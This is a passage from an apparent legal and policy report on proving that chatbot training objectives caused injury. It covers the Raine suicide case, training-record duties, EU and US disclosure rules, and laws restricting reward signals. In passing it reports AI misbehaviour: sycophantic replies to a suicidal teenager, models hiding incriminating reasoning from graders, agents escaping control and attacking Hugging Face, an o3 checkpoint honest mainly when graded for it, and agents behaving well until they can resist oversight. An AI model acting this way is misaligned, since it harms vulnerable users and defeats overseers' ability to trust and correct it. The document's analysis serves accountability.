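Drug cases rely on rates like these because nobody can rerun a patient's life without the drug, but an expert can rerun a conversation. Suppose an expert submits the man's message 1,000 times to each model and gets the rates from the earlier invented example. The model trained with an approval weight of 0.8 flatters him 400 times and the one trained with a weight of 0.4 does so 80 times, so the excess share is 80%. If chance affects the two models' answers independently, the probability that the safer model would have given him an honest answer is 92%.

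Replaying the user's conversation with a safer model should be better evidence than any population rate, but the expert needs the exact model version, system prompt and stored memories. The method works best for short conversations. Over several months, a user who received different replies would have written different messages, so the expert would be replaying a conversation that would never have happened with the safer model.

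A high figure for the first two links doesn't prove the other two. If jurors think it 80% likely that the answer persuaded the man to stop, and 80% likely that stopping caused the stroke, the whole chain comes to:

**0.75 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 48%**

With the 92% from the rerun, it would be 59%. Jurors don't usually multiply probabilities like this, but a developer's expert might do it for them. The hardest step to prove could also be that stopping the tablets caused the stroke. If stopping them made a stroke 1.6 times as likely, statistics alone would put the probability that it caused his stroke at only 37.5%, and his doctors would need more specific evidence, such as a sharp rise in his blood pressure after he stopped.

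### Which version Adam Raine used

Adam Raine's parents have his transcripts, so they can show what ChatGPT told him. To blame a training objective, they also need to know which version of GPT-4o wrote each reply. Adam died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic update on 25 April, so the thumbs-up signal used to train that update cannot have affected anything he read.

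The relevant versions are those ChatGPT ran between September 2024, when Adam began using it regularly, and 11 April 2025. Those from January onwards matter most, because the family's *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT was discussing suicide methods with him by then. OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o, so more than one version may have answered him. OpenAI describes the thumbs-up signal as an addition, which suggests that earlier versions lacked it, although their other signals could also have rewarded agreement.

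The complaint also relies on timing. It alleges that after OpenAI changed its Model Spec on 12 February 2025, Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and that messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. This is weak evidence about training, because a new Spec does not necessarily mean a retrained model, and a teenager whose distress was deepening might have written more anyway. The February change also cannot explain the alleged conversations about methods in January. The May 2024 Spec fits the dates better, because it came before all of Adam's conversations.

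Test results also need to match the version of the model that the injured person used. The 73.5% score on longer self-harm conversations comes from a document OpenAI published in August 2025 and may describe a later version of GPT-4o than the one Adam used.

The Raines may find it easier to blame the missing safeguards than the reward. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation software gave Adam's last photograph a self-harm risk of 0%, and that ChatGPT could already cut off requests for copyrighted text. If the system had detected the danger and ended the conversation, the model's tendency to agree might not have mattered. To prove that, the family would not need to know how OpenAI trained any version of the model.

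### OpenAI's defence and the family's reply

OpenAI's November 2025 answer to the Raines' complaint listed "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" among the possible causes of Adam's death, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*. Tuquero (2025) reports in PolitiFact that OpenAI's terms prohibit using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm, and that the company says Adam showed risk factors long before he used ChatGPT. OpenAI also says Adam told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly asked people close to him for help and been ignored, Insurance Journal (2025) reports.

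OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Its lawyers argue that he disguised his intentions to get around these warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". Edelson says in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) that OpenAI is blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Another of the family's lawyers, J. Eli Wade-Scott, told Tuquero that ChatGPT was the last thing Adam talked to and gave him "a last pep talk". The complaint also says the chatbot often gave no warning, even in a first exchange. OpenAI says the family quoted selectively, and it has given the court the full transcripts under seal.

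The misuse argument looks weak. In California, misuse defeats a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and the maker has to prove this. OpenAI expected users to raise suicide with ChatGPT, because its May 2024 Model Spec covered how the model should respond when they did. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which Tuquero calculates is 1.2 million people a week.

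Adam's history is a better argument for OpenAI. With so many distressed users, some will die whatever the chatbot tells them, so a suicide after such conversations does not prove that they caused it. Earlier suicidal thoughts don't rule out causation either, since a substantial factor need not be the only one. The family needs evidence of replies that changed what Adam did, and the complaint quotes at least one. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to leave it. That reply is more useful for proving the third link than hundreds of merely agreeable ones.

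The 100 referrals are also relevant to the same causal link. They might show that Adam ignored good advice, but a referral could have little effect if it was followed by an invitation to keep talking. Jurors would have to see where the referrals appeared in the conversations and what came next, especially if he was exchanging hundreds of messages a day.

Disputes over what else may have caused the injury can also expose a family's private life. In the California social media cases, the companies and teenage plaintiffs argued in September 2026 over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Someone who sues over a chatbot will probably face similar questions, and the evidence may come from the chatbot's logs.

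### When no single reward explains the behaviour

If either of two reward signals alone would have taught the model to flatter, neither counts as a cause under a strict but-for test, because the model would have learned flattery without it. California makes an exception when separate causes would each have produced the whole harm, but the man's lawyers can avoid the problem by challenging the complete objective. One developer chose both signals, so the lawyers can compare the model with one trained with neither.

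Proving that the objective caused the injury is harder if different companies supplied the training signals, for example if one company trained the base model and another trained it further for a health app. The Supreme Court of California addressed a similar problem with asbestos in *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997). It held that a claimant doesn't have to prove whose fibres caused the cancer, only that a maker's product contributed substantially to the total dose and so to the risk. Courts have not extended this rule to chatbots, and a reward is harder to measure than a dose of asbestos. Mukherjee and Chang propose mapping the causes in a graph and using it to divide responsibility among developers, companies that fine-tune or deploy the model, and users. A graph would help jurors follow the argument, but experiments would still be needed to show how much each party contributed.

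A reward can also affect conversations it never scored, as happened with OpenAI's goblins. A developer that had rewarded agreement in only one personality could truthfully tell jurors that it had never applied that reward to the ordinary chatbot. The man's lawyers would need an ablation that tested the ordinary chatbot after training with and without the reward. The version that wrote the harmful reply may also have learned its flattery from reused training examples shaped by a reward the developer had already retired, so after identifying that version, the lawyers would still have to check the rewards used for earlier ones.

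The most difficult case is a model that learns a goal nobody rewarded, such as the chatbot that warns only people who ask, because its training prompts were all direct questions. The reward has no bad weight to lower, and retraining with a different weight might change nothing, because the but-for cause is the lack of other kinds of prompt. The plaintiff's lawyers should then propose better training data as the alternative design, or bring a negligence claim about testing, since the developer's records will disprove a claim that blames the reward.

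### Whether developers can foresee such behaviour

Unrewarded behaviour also raises the question of what a developer should have expected. California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, may produce an early answer. It concerns a cyberattack in July by about 700 of the company's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI presumably didn't set out to reward attacks on other companies, but the state argues that the company's poor security practices made this one "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

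According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. Incidents from before July would be good evidence that OpenAI had been warned, but later ones would show very little about what it could foresee. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents.

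The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab". That response may help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it also makes it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

The suit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, not a defective product, so a ruling would not bind a court hearing an injury claim. But if a judge accepted that a developer can foresee a general kind of misbehaviour without predicting the particular attack, injury claimants could make the same argument about flattery.

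### Malfunction as a substitute for mechanism

Some claimants will never obtain the records they need to prove the first link. The *Restatement* has a separate rule for accidents that suggest a defect by themselves. If a new car's seat collapses at a red light, jurors can infer that the car was defective without knowing which part failed. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and other causes must not fully explain it. Ramakrishnan's proposal for negligence cases and the EU's presumption about obvious malfunctions rest on similar reasoning.

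Whether the inference is fair for a chatbot depends on the excess share, meaning the fraction of its harmful replies that the defect accounts for. Even a well-designed model will give some harmful replies. If it would give 1 per million and the disputed model gives 4, the excess share is three-quarters, and jurors who infer from one harmful reply that a defect was to blame will usually be right. If the disputed model gives 1.6 per million, the share is only three-eighths, and they will usually be wrong. The inference should be strongest for the worst replies, such as those encouraging suicide, because a well-designed model should almost never give them. It is much weaker for a mildly flattering answer about tablets.

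A malfunction rule can therefore replace proof of how the training went wrong, but the plaintiff must still prove that the reply influenced the person and that the injury followed. Strict liability has the same limit. Gabison and Xian (2025) note in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that many scholars favour strict liability for AI failures because the systems are opaque. Under that rule, the Raines would still have to answer OpenAI's argument that Adam was suicidal before he used ChatGPT.

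The rule also limits what a court can order. If jurors reach a verdict without examining the reward signals, the judge has little basis for ordering the developer to change any of them. A claimant can reasonably lead with malfunction when seeking compensation, but has to prove the first link to get the developer to train its next model differently.

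## The records a developer would need to keep

A user can keep a transcript of an AI system's answer, but only the developer can record how it trained the model that wrote the answer. If the developer didn't record during training how much weight the reward signal gave to approval, a court order two years later may not recover that information. The developer therefore has to keep the record before any dispute arises, in enough detail for an outside expert to repeat part of the training.

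### What to record

| Record | Question it answers in a lawsuit | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of reward signals, with the purpose and source of each | What did the developer reward? | 10 years after withdrawing the model |
| Weights for each run, including β | Was a weight of 0.8 a choice or a coding error? | 10 years after withdrawal |
| Dated changes, with reasons, objections and approvers | What did the developer know, and who decided? | 10 years after withdrawal |
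| Instructions to human raters and grading models | Did the developer ask for agreeable answers? | 10 years after withdrawal |
| Reward-model versions, with a random sample of scored answers | Is the expert testing the reward model that actually ran? | 10 years after withdrawal for released models, 3 years for others |
| Audit and A/B results | Would a safer setting have been nearly as useful? | 10 years after withdrawal |
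| Known side effects | Could the developer foresee the harm, and did it warn users? | 10 years after withdrawal |
| Release decisions | Which version wrote the reply, and why did the developer release it? | 10 years after withdrawal |
| Checkpoints | Would the model have answered differently before the change? | 10 years for released versions and those on either side of a reward change, 1 year for others |

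These periods are suggestions. Matrix Requirements' *Technical Documentation under the AI Act* notes that EU law already requires providers of high-risk systems to keep documentation for at least ten years after a system goes on the market. For a chatbot it makes more sense to count from the day the developer withdraws the model, because people can be injured until then. A long period also matters because children may sue years after an injury. In California the time limit for an injury claim is generally two years, but it doesn't normally start until the injured person turns 18, so someone hurt at ten could sue at nineteen.

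Checkpoints take up the most space. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, and a checkpoint from which training can resume might need eight times that. Fifty of them would fill 800 terabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storage would cost $192,000 a year, far less than the cost of running tens of thousands of chips for months. Privacy is a better reason than storage cost to delete records. An approval signal comes from real people's conversations, some about their health, so the developer should remove identifying details from the sample of scored answers and keep only totals for the rest.

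Software should fill in as much of the record as possible, because developers can be wrong about their own training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses a case in which OpenAI found that the models grading answers in some reinforcement learning runs had also seen the written reasoning behind them. A model graded on its reasoning may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts. An inventory written from memory would have missed the graders' access to that reasoning. For each entry, software should therefore use the code that ran to list what the grader could see.

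The record also has to cover the earlier models and training runs that contributed to a model. If a developer combines nine specialist models into one, the record needs an inventory for each specialist and a note of how the developer combined them. It should also show whether answers that scored well in one run became training examples for the next, as happened with OpenAI's goblins. Otherwise a developer could stop using a reward signal and lose track of its effects on later models.

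Here is an illustrative entry for a user-approval signal. The developer, dates and figures are invented.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Signal | User approval, version 7 |
| Purpose | Make answers more useful to the people who asked for them |
| Source | Reward model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from October to January |
| What the reward model sees | The user's message and the final answer, without the model's reasoning |
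| Rater instructions | None; users see two buttons |
| Weight | 0.4 in run 11 and 0.8 in run 12, with a quality weight of 1 and β at 0.1 in both |
| Change | 3 February 2026; users had described the run 11 model as cold |
| Approver | Head of post-training |
| Objection | Health reviewer, 5 February: people click before they know whether the advice worked |
| Audit | Flattering answers to 500 prompts about stopping medicine: 8% after run 11, 40% after run 12 |
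| A/B test | Thumbs-up clicks rose by 4% |
| Known side effects | More praise for users' plans; nobody has tested subjects other than health |
| Release decision | Released 2 March on the strength of the A/B test; the health audit could not block a release |
| Files kept | Released version, checkpoints before and after the change, reward model, 30,000 scored answers |

With this entry, the man's lawyers could show that 0.8 was a deliberate choice, offer 0.4 as the alternative and prove that someone had warned the company. The entry would also help the developer, since the complaints about a cold model are evidence that the safer weight had a drawback. Even so, most company lawyers would hate to have the warning in writing.

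### Reward Reports

Thomas Gilbert and colleagues proposed a document of this kind in 2022 in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, which divides a machine-learning task into data, model and reward. Developers could already describe data in "datasheets" and models in "model cards", so the paper suggested a third document for the reward. Designers use the blank template in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* to record who owns the system, when each reward is active and whom people can contact about it. They also have to justify using reinforcement learning by comparing it with a fixed model or hand-written rules. They are meant to update the report as the system changes.

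The template was meant to help designers, regulators and the public discuss a system. A version for litigation would have to add the exact weights for each run, the names of approvers and saved files, because an expert can't repeat a training run using only a description of the system's purpose.

Reward Reports seem to have been little used. Model cards, and the longer system cards that followed them, became routine, but no leading chatbot developer appears to publish Reward Reports. Mistral's point values for *Magistral* provide some of the same information for one model. OpenAI's accounts of the sycophantic update and the goblins also provide some, but OpenAI published them only after something had gone wrong. Nathan Lambert, one of Gilbert's co-authors, later noted in his textbook that the makers of the most complex models still withhold much of this information.

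### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act comes closest to legally requiring developers to document a training objective. Annex IV covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education. The text on the European Commission's website requires providers to document "what the system is designed to optimise for", key design choices and any trade-offs made to comply with the Act. The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) similarly requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to describe "what the model is designed to optimise for", along with the rationale and assumptions behind key design choices.

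Neither annex mentions reward signals or their weights. Both require "the relevance of the different parameters", which a strict regulator could read as including reward weights, though engineers would probably take it to mean something else. The amount of detail is also flexible, because the opening of *Annex XI* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". A developer might write that it optimized its model for helpful, honest and safe answers. A regulator could learn little about the reward signal from that description, just as no one could tell from the phrase "for better medical explanations" that a model was rewarded for 50-word answers.

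The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way to show compliance, doesn't settle how much detail is enough. Under its transparency chapter, signatories commit to write model documentation and keep it up to date (European Commission, 2025). The standard form covers training methods, design choices and the objective, but only in a general description a few hundred words long. The sample entry above wouldn't fit, and a leading model might need dozens of them. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, have further documentation duties under the Code's safety and security chapter.

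These records are not public. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must give the technical documentation to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, when it asks. Under the European Commission's *Annex XII*, a company that builds a health app on the model receives different information, such as the model's intended tasks and technical requirements, but not what the model optimizes for. The app's maker could therefore comply with the Act without learning that the model was trained with a strong reward for user approval. Annex IV documents, which Hogan Lovells describes as a key part of the assessment a high-risk system must pass, go mainly to national authorities. An injured person could still ask a European court to order the developer to disclose its own copy of the records.

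The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. RiskTemplate (2026) reports that fines became possible on 2 August 2026, at up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has delayed the rules for high-risk systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The Omnibus also expands the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so the office may be better able to ask for more than a general description.

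### What American developers disclose

Behaviour specifications describe the answers a developer wants, and OpenAI deliberately leaves the training recipe out of its own. System cards report test results and sometimes mention a reward signal. GPT-5's card disclosed that OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal but did not give the score's weight.

State laws on frontier AI have a different purpose. TensorFeed explains that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet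 SB 53 and the EU Code, covers catastrophic and systemic risks. A chatbot that harms patients one at a time would probably fall outside such a framework, even if it harmed thousands. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require safety frameworks and incident reports, but not a list of rewards.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

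卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, summarises OpenAI's training safety guidelines in Chinese. OpenAI says each safety case should cover how the company reviewed its training data and tuned its graders. A member of another team then writes a dissenting report, and the training team must respond. The senior leaders who review the case, including the chief scientist, can each veto the training run. OpenAI also wants tamper-proof transcripts of everything its models do in reinforcement learning, and ablations to find the cause of serious misbehaviour.

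A company that did all this would have much of the record described here, including the objections and the evidence for an audit. But the guidelines are mainly about models that escape control or sabotage safeguards. The summary doesn't mention reward weights or a score for each transcript, and an ordinary change to the chatbot's tone might not get the same scrutiny.

The White House accord of September 2026 is vaguer. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that six developers promised controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models, outside assessments and a board committee to review compliance, and that the accord has no enforcement mechanism. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company is to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and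 announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. None of these dates is a deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The auditors could choose to examine rewards, but none of the reported commitments requires it.

| Document | Who receives it | Reward signals | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex XI | AI Office, on request | In general terms | Not expressly |
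| AI Act, Annex IV | National authorities | In general terms | Not expressly |
| Behaviour specifications | Public | No | No |
| System cards | Public | Sometimes | Not usually |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act frameworks | Public | Not required | Not required |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Senior leaders, oversight bodies and auditors | Partly, through grader tuning | Not mentioned |
| White House accord | Auditors and board committees | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

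### Proving that the record matches the training run

A developer that had trained with a weight of 0.8 could write 0.4 in the record, either at the time or after a complaint arrived. Later changes are easy to detect if the developer runs the file through a hash function on the day of the run and sends the result to a regulator or timestamping service. The result, called a hash, is a short string of characters that changes completely if even one digit in the file changes. The developer keeps the file itself, and if it still produces the same hash years later, nobody has altered it. The developer also adds random characters to the file before hashing it, so that a rival who sees the hash can't find the weights by trying likely values until one matches.

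A fingerprint does nothing about a record that was false from the start. For that, an expert can use arithmetic. Suppose the log contains both answers from the tablets example, with their quality scores, approval scores and total rewards:

**(w₁ × 0.9) + (w₂ × 0.4) = 1.22**

**(w₁ × 0.6) + (w₂ × 0.9) = 1.32**

The only weights that fit the totals are 1 for quality and 0.8 for approval, so a record that gives the approval weight as 0.4 must be wrong. With ten signals, the expert would need at least ten sufficiently different answers, which are easy to find when a training run scores millions. Training software often adjusts the totals further, so the log has to store each one before that happens. A dishonest developer could invent the scores too, but it would have to keep them consistent across the whole log and with the reward model it hands over.

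The strongest check is to repeat segments of the training, from one saved checkpoint to the next, under the recorded settings. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the developer misreported the weight in 50 of them. Repeating 20 segments chosen at random gives a 64% chance of including at least one of the misreported segments, and repeating 60 raises that to 95%. Repeating 60 would cost about 6% of what the original computing did, which is still a great deal of money for a leading model.

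Researchers call a record that supports this kind of check a "proof of learning", but others have found ways to forge such proofs. Even without forgery, runs don't match perfectly, and the allowance an expert makes for that could hide a small change in a weight, though probably not a doubling of it.

Special chips can also produce a signed statement of which program they ran. Checking it would take much less computing than repeating the run, but the court would have to trust the chipmaker, and the developer would have to turn the feature on before training.

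Having outsiders watch the training as it happens may be more practical. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to admit four groups of assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's promise of access to materials including checkpoints, source code and training data. One group, METR, is to study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside the company, partly to find out whether training gives models an incentive to undermine the controls placed on them. OpenAI also promised Apollo records of its "training interventions", which could well include changes to rewards.

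Apollo will publish its conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence behind them, according to Mowshowitz. Apollo may say how the cuts affect what readers can assess. This compromise is reasonable for public reports, though a court would want the evidence itself. EconoTimes reported in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) that Apollo has already complained that OpenAI narrowed its access, which might prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion. A claimant who relied on assessors to vouch for a training log would need to know which parts of the training the assessors had been allowed to see.

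For most runs, deposited fingerprints and the arithmetic check should be enough. Repeating segments makes sense when a large case depends on a disputed weight.

### Whether honest records invite lawsuits

A developer's lawyers might well advise against creating the sample entry, because an outsider could prove very little about the weight without it, and the health reviewer's objection would look terrible to a jury. Staff who expect their notes to appear in court may stop raising objections in writing or running tests that could produce bad news. This is a serious drawback, because the developer that looked hardest for problems would have the most damaging files.

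An invented example shows how penalties for missing records could change the advice. Suppose a developer expects 40% of the suits against it to concern bad designs. With full records, it would lose 70% of those and 10% of the rest:

**(0.4 × 0.7) + (0.6 × 0.1) = 34%**

If a developer would lose only 25% of all suits without records, it does better by keeping no records. But if jurors could presume a defect whenever required records were missing, and the developer then lost 50% of suits without them, it would do better by keeping them.

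American law gives developers only part of the incentive to keep these records. The duty to preserve evidence doesn't require anyone to create a record. California's risk-benefit test helps more, because a developer without records would struggle to justify its design. But the developer has to do this only in strict liability cases, and only after the claimant shows that the design caused the harm. A claimant without records may be unable to show that. Courts have yet to decide whether the EU's presumption about undisclosed evidence covers a document that never existed. A legislature could remove the doubt by listing the records a developer must create and letting courts draw an adverse inference (an assumption that the record would have hurt the developer's case) when one is missing. The list should include the results of basic tests, so that a developer couldn't protect itself by not running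 them.

A developer that fears leaks could deposit its records confidentially with a regulator or independent custodian, who would release them only to a court or an authorised auditor. This would protect trade secrets and prevent later tampering, but the records would be just as damaging once a court had them. It also depends on finding competent auditors. OpenAI has said it supports two California bills that might help: SB 813, on independent safety assessments, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors.

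A safe harbour would protect a developer from some of the legal consequences of its own records. American law already gives hospitals similar protection: their reports to patient-safety organisations are generally privileged, so that staff will describe mistakes frankly. A broad safe harbour for AI developers would be dangerous, because a developer could record that its model flattered 40% of patients, release it anyway and keep the finding from the jury.

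A narrower safe harbour could cover staff's written criticism of a reward for a fixed period, say 60 days, while the company investigated. If the company corrected the problem within that time, claimants couldn't use the criticism to seek punitive damages, but they could still obtain the weights, the test results and the dates. The protection would end if the company did nothing. In the sample entry, the developer would lose the protection on 6 April, 60 days after the reviewer objected, if the approval weight was still 0.8.

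## Laws and settlements that govern what a system optimizes

Good training records would let a regulator enforce a rule about the reward itself, without waiting for someone to be injured. Legislatures could ban developers from using certain reward signals, and courts could do the same in the orders that end lawsuits, but hardly any have. Most rules that seem to restrict an objective instead restrict a company's purpose, the data its system may use or the techniques its users can see.

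### Laws and bills that mention optimization

In July 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees brokers and investment advisers, proposed a rule that came close to regulating what a system optimizes. It would have covered any technology that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". If the technology put the firm's interests ahead of investors', the firm would have had to "eliminate, or neutralize the effect of" the conflict. If a firm earned money on each trade, a trading app that learned to make customers trade more often might have broken the rule even if its reward did not include revenue. Critics complained that the definition could cover an ordinary spreadsheet, and the SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

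The Cyberspace Administration of China first published its measures on human-like AI services in draft in December 2025. The draft prohibited providers from adopting certain "design goals", including replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology and inducing dependence. This restricts what a provider intends, which may differ from the objective it codes. A company that wanted to comfort lonely people but rewarded its chatbot for long conversations could truthfully deny having a forbidden goal, though a regulator with access to the reward code might still infer one.

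California's AB 1064 (2025) dealt with the model's behaviour. It would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to children if the chatbot was foreseeably capable of certain harms. These included "prioritizing validation" of the user's beliefs over factual accuracy or the child's safety, and "optimizing engagement" in a way that overrode the chatbot's safety guardrails. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, warning that it could amount to a total ban on children's use of these products. His concern was reasonable, because almost any chatbot is capable of occasionally flattering a child.

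Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 243, on the same day. An early version would have required operators to prevent their chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that requirement. The final law requires operators to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and to remind children at least every three hours to take a break.

Washington State went further in 2026 with House Bill 2225, which takes effect in January 2027. It targets "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors, such as excessive praise meant to prolong use. An investigator can look for such praise in transcripts without knowing how the developer trained the model, but the developer can also filter it out without changing the training reward.

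US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products and create a federal claim for defective design, but it wouldn't forbid training a system toward any particular objective. Its main benefit to someone suing over a chatbot would be to remove the argument over whether the chatbot is a product.

Laws on "addictive feeds" restrict the data a feed can use. New York's SAFE for Kids Act (2024) requires parental consent before a platform shows a child a feed "based, in whole or in part, on information associated with the user". The requirement takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. California has a similar law, and Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) challenges its restrictions on personalized feeds. Meta sued separately because the Ninth Circuit had ruled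 that Meta had to take part in any challenge to the law as it applies to Meta's own feeds.

A platform could obey a law of this kind and still maximize time spent. It could work out which videos hold the average viewer longest and show every child the same list. The feed would use no information about the child, so it would hold attention less well than a personalized one.

*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, published in *Science* in 2024 by Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues, makes the most direct proposal. It argues that governments should not let anyone build sufficiently capable agents that plan towards a goal over a long period. Such an agent could have an incentive to stop people from interfering with its reward. Testing the finished agent could not rule this out, because it might behave well until it had a chance to succeed. The late o3 checkpoint makes this worry more plausible,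 because it kept its promises mainly when it believed a grader rewarded honesty.

In classic reinforcement learning, the horizon is partly a number that a regulator could read in the code. Developers multiply each reward by a discount factor, γ (gamma), once for every step of delay:

**total = r₀ + (γ × r₁) + (γ² × r₂) + …**

With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of an immediate one. With γ at 0.9999, it counts for about 90%. But a step can be one word or a whole day's work, so a legal limit on γ would mean little without a definition of a step. Developers of language models also often give one undiscounted reward at the end of a task, so the length of the task sets the horizon. Companies now sell agents that work for hours at a time, and they would strongly contest where the law drew the line between a long task and a long-term goal.

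### Evading a ban on rewarding time spent

Suppose a law forbids developers from rewarding a chatbot for the time users spend with it. A developer deletes the signal that counted minutes and rewards the number of messages each user sends instead. The developer has obeyed the law, but people who send more messages usually stay longer, so the new signal still tends to reward time spent.

How much the ban achieves depends on the correlation between the two measures. If they have a simple linear relationship, then:

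**rise in time spent = correlation × rise in the rewarded measure**

Both rises are in standard deviations, a measure of how much conversations normally vary. Say the average conversation lasts 20 minutes with a standard deviation of 10, and training raises whatever the developer rewards by one standard deviation. These invented correlations give:

| Rewarded measure | Correlation with time spent | Average conversation after training |
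|---|---|---|
| Minutes (banned) | 1.0 | 30 minutes |
| Messages the user sends | 0.9 | 29 minutes |
| Whether the user returns the next day | 0.5 | 25 minutes |
| Whether an independent check finds the answer correct | 0.1 | 21 minutes |

The developer keeps nine of the ten extra minutes by switching to messages. Correlations can change during training, so the actual number could be higher or lower. For example, the chatbot might learn to ask many quick questions, which would add messages but little time.

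Legislators could respond by banning any signal whose correlation with time spent is above 0.5. The developer could then combine four signals that are uncorrelated with each other, each with a correlation of 0.4 with time spent. Their equally weighted sum would have a correlation of 0.4 × √4, or 0.8, and the average conversation would last 28 minutes. The law would therefore have to apply to the total reward.

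A limit on the total reward could also do harm. A good maths tutor may keep a student talking longer than a bad one, so a reward for learning would probably correlate with time too. A fairer test would be whether the developer rewards length when quality is equal. An expert could check this with pairs of answers that are identical except that one ends with a question that serves only to prolong the conversation. If the added question usually raises the score, the developer is rewarding engagement, even if it calls the signal something else.

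Even that test can miss a developer that selects for time spent without rewarding anything related to it. Suppose the developer trains ten versions of a model, equally good on average, and releases the one that keeps users longest in an A/B test. If the versions' average times vary with a standard deviation of one minute, the released version will typically keep users about 1.5 minutes longer than the average version. To prevent this, a ban would have to cover release decisions as well as rewards.

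Asking whose interest the technology serves, as the SEC does, would handle these substitutes better than a list of forbidden measures. This approach would require evidence of why the developer chose the measure, which is one more reason to make developers record the purpose of each signal and the grounds for each release.

### A harmful objective the judge would not change

A New Mexico judge has already heard detailed evidence about what Meta's algorithms maximize. The state sued the company for creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the health or safety of the whole community. Chief District Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August 2026, in the First Judicial District Court of New Mexico's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

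Arvind Narayanan, the state's expert on social media algorithms, testified that recommendation systems select posts according to goals their developers set. An internal Meta presentation from June 2023 described the ranking of teenagers' feeds as "especially driven by engagement terms". Narayanan listed alternatives, including optimizing for educational goals, asking users more often what they value and measuring value over longer periods than Meta's usual short experiments. Biedscheid accepted that maximizing engagement was not the only way to design the algorithms. He also found that Meta had designed features to optimize engagement and that these features harmed teenagers.

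The judge found that Meta's systems recommended vulnerable children's accounts to sexual predators when the algorithms predicted that this would lead to engagement. This harm had little to do with hours of use. In a 2019 internal test, 26% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. A ranking system trained only to predict engagement does not distinguish a predator's interest in children from any other interest.

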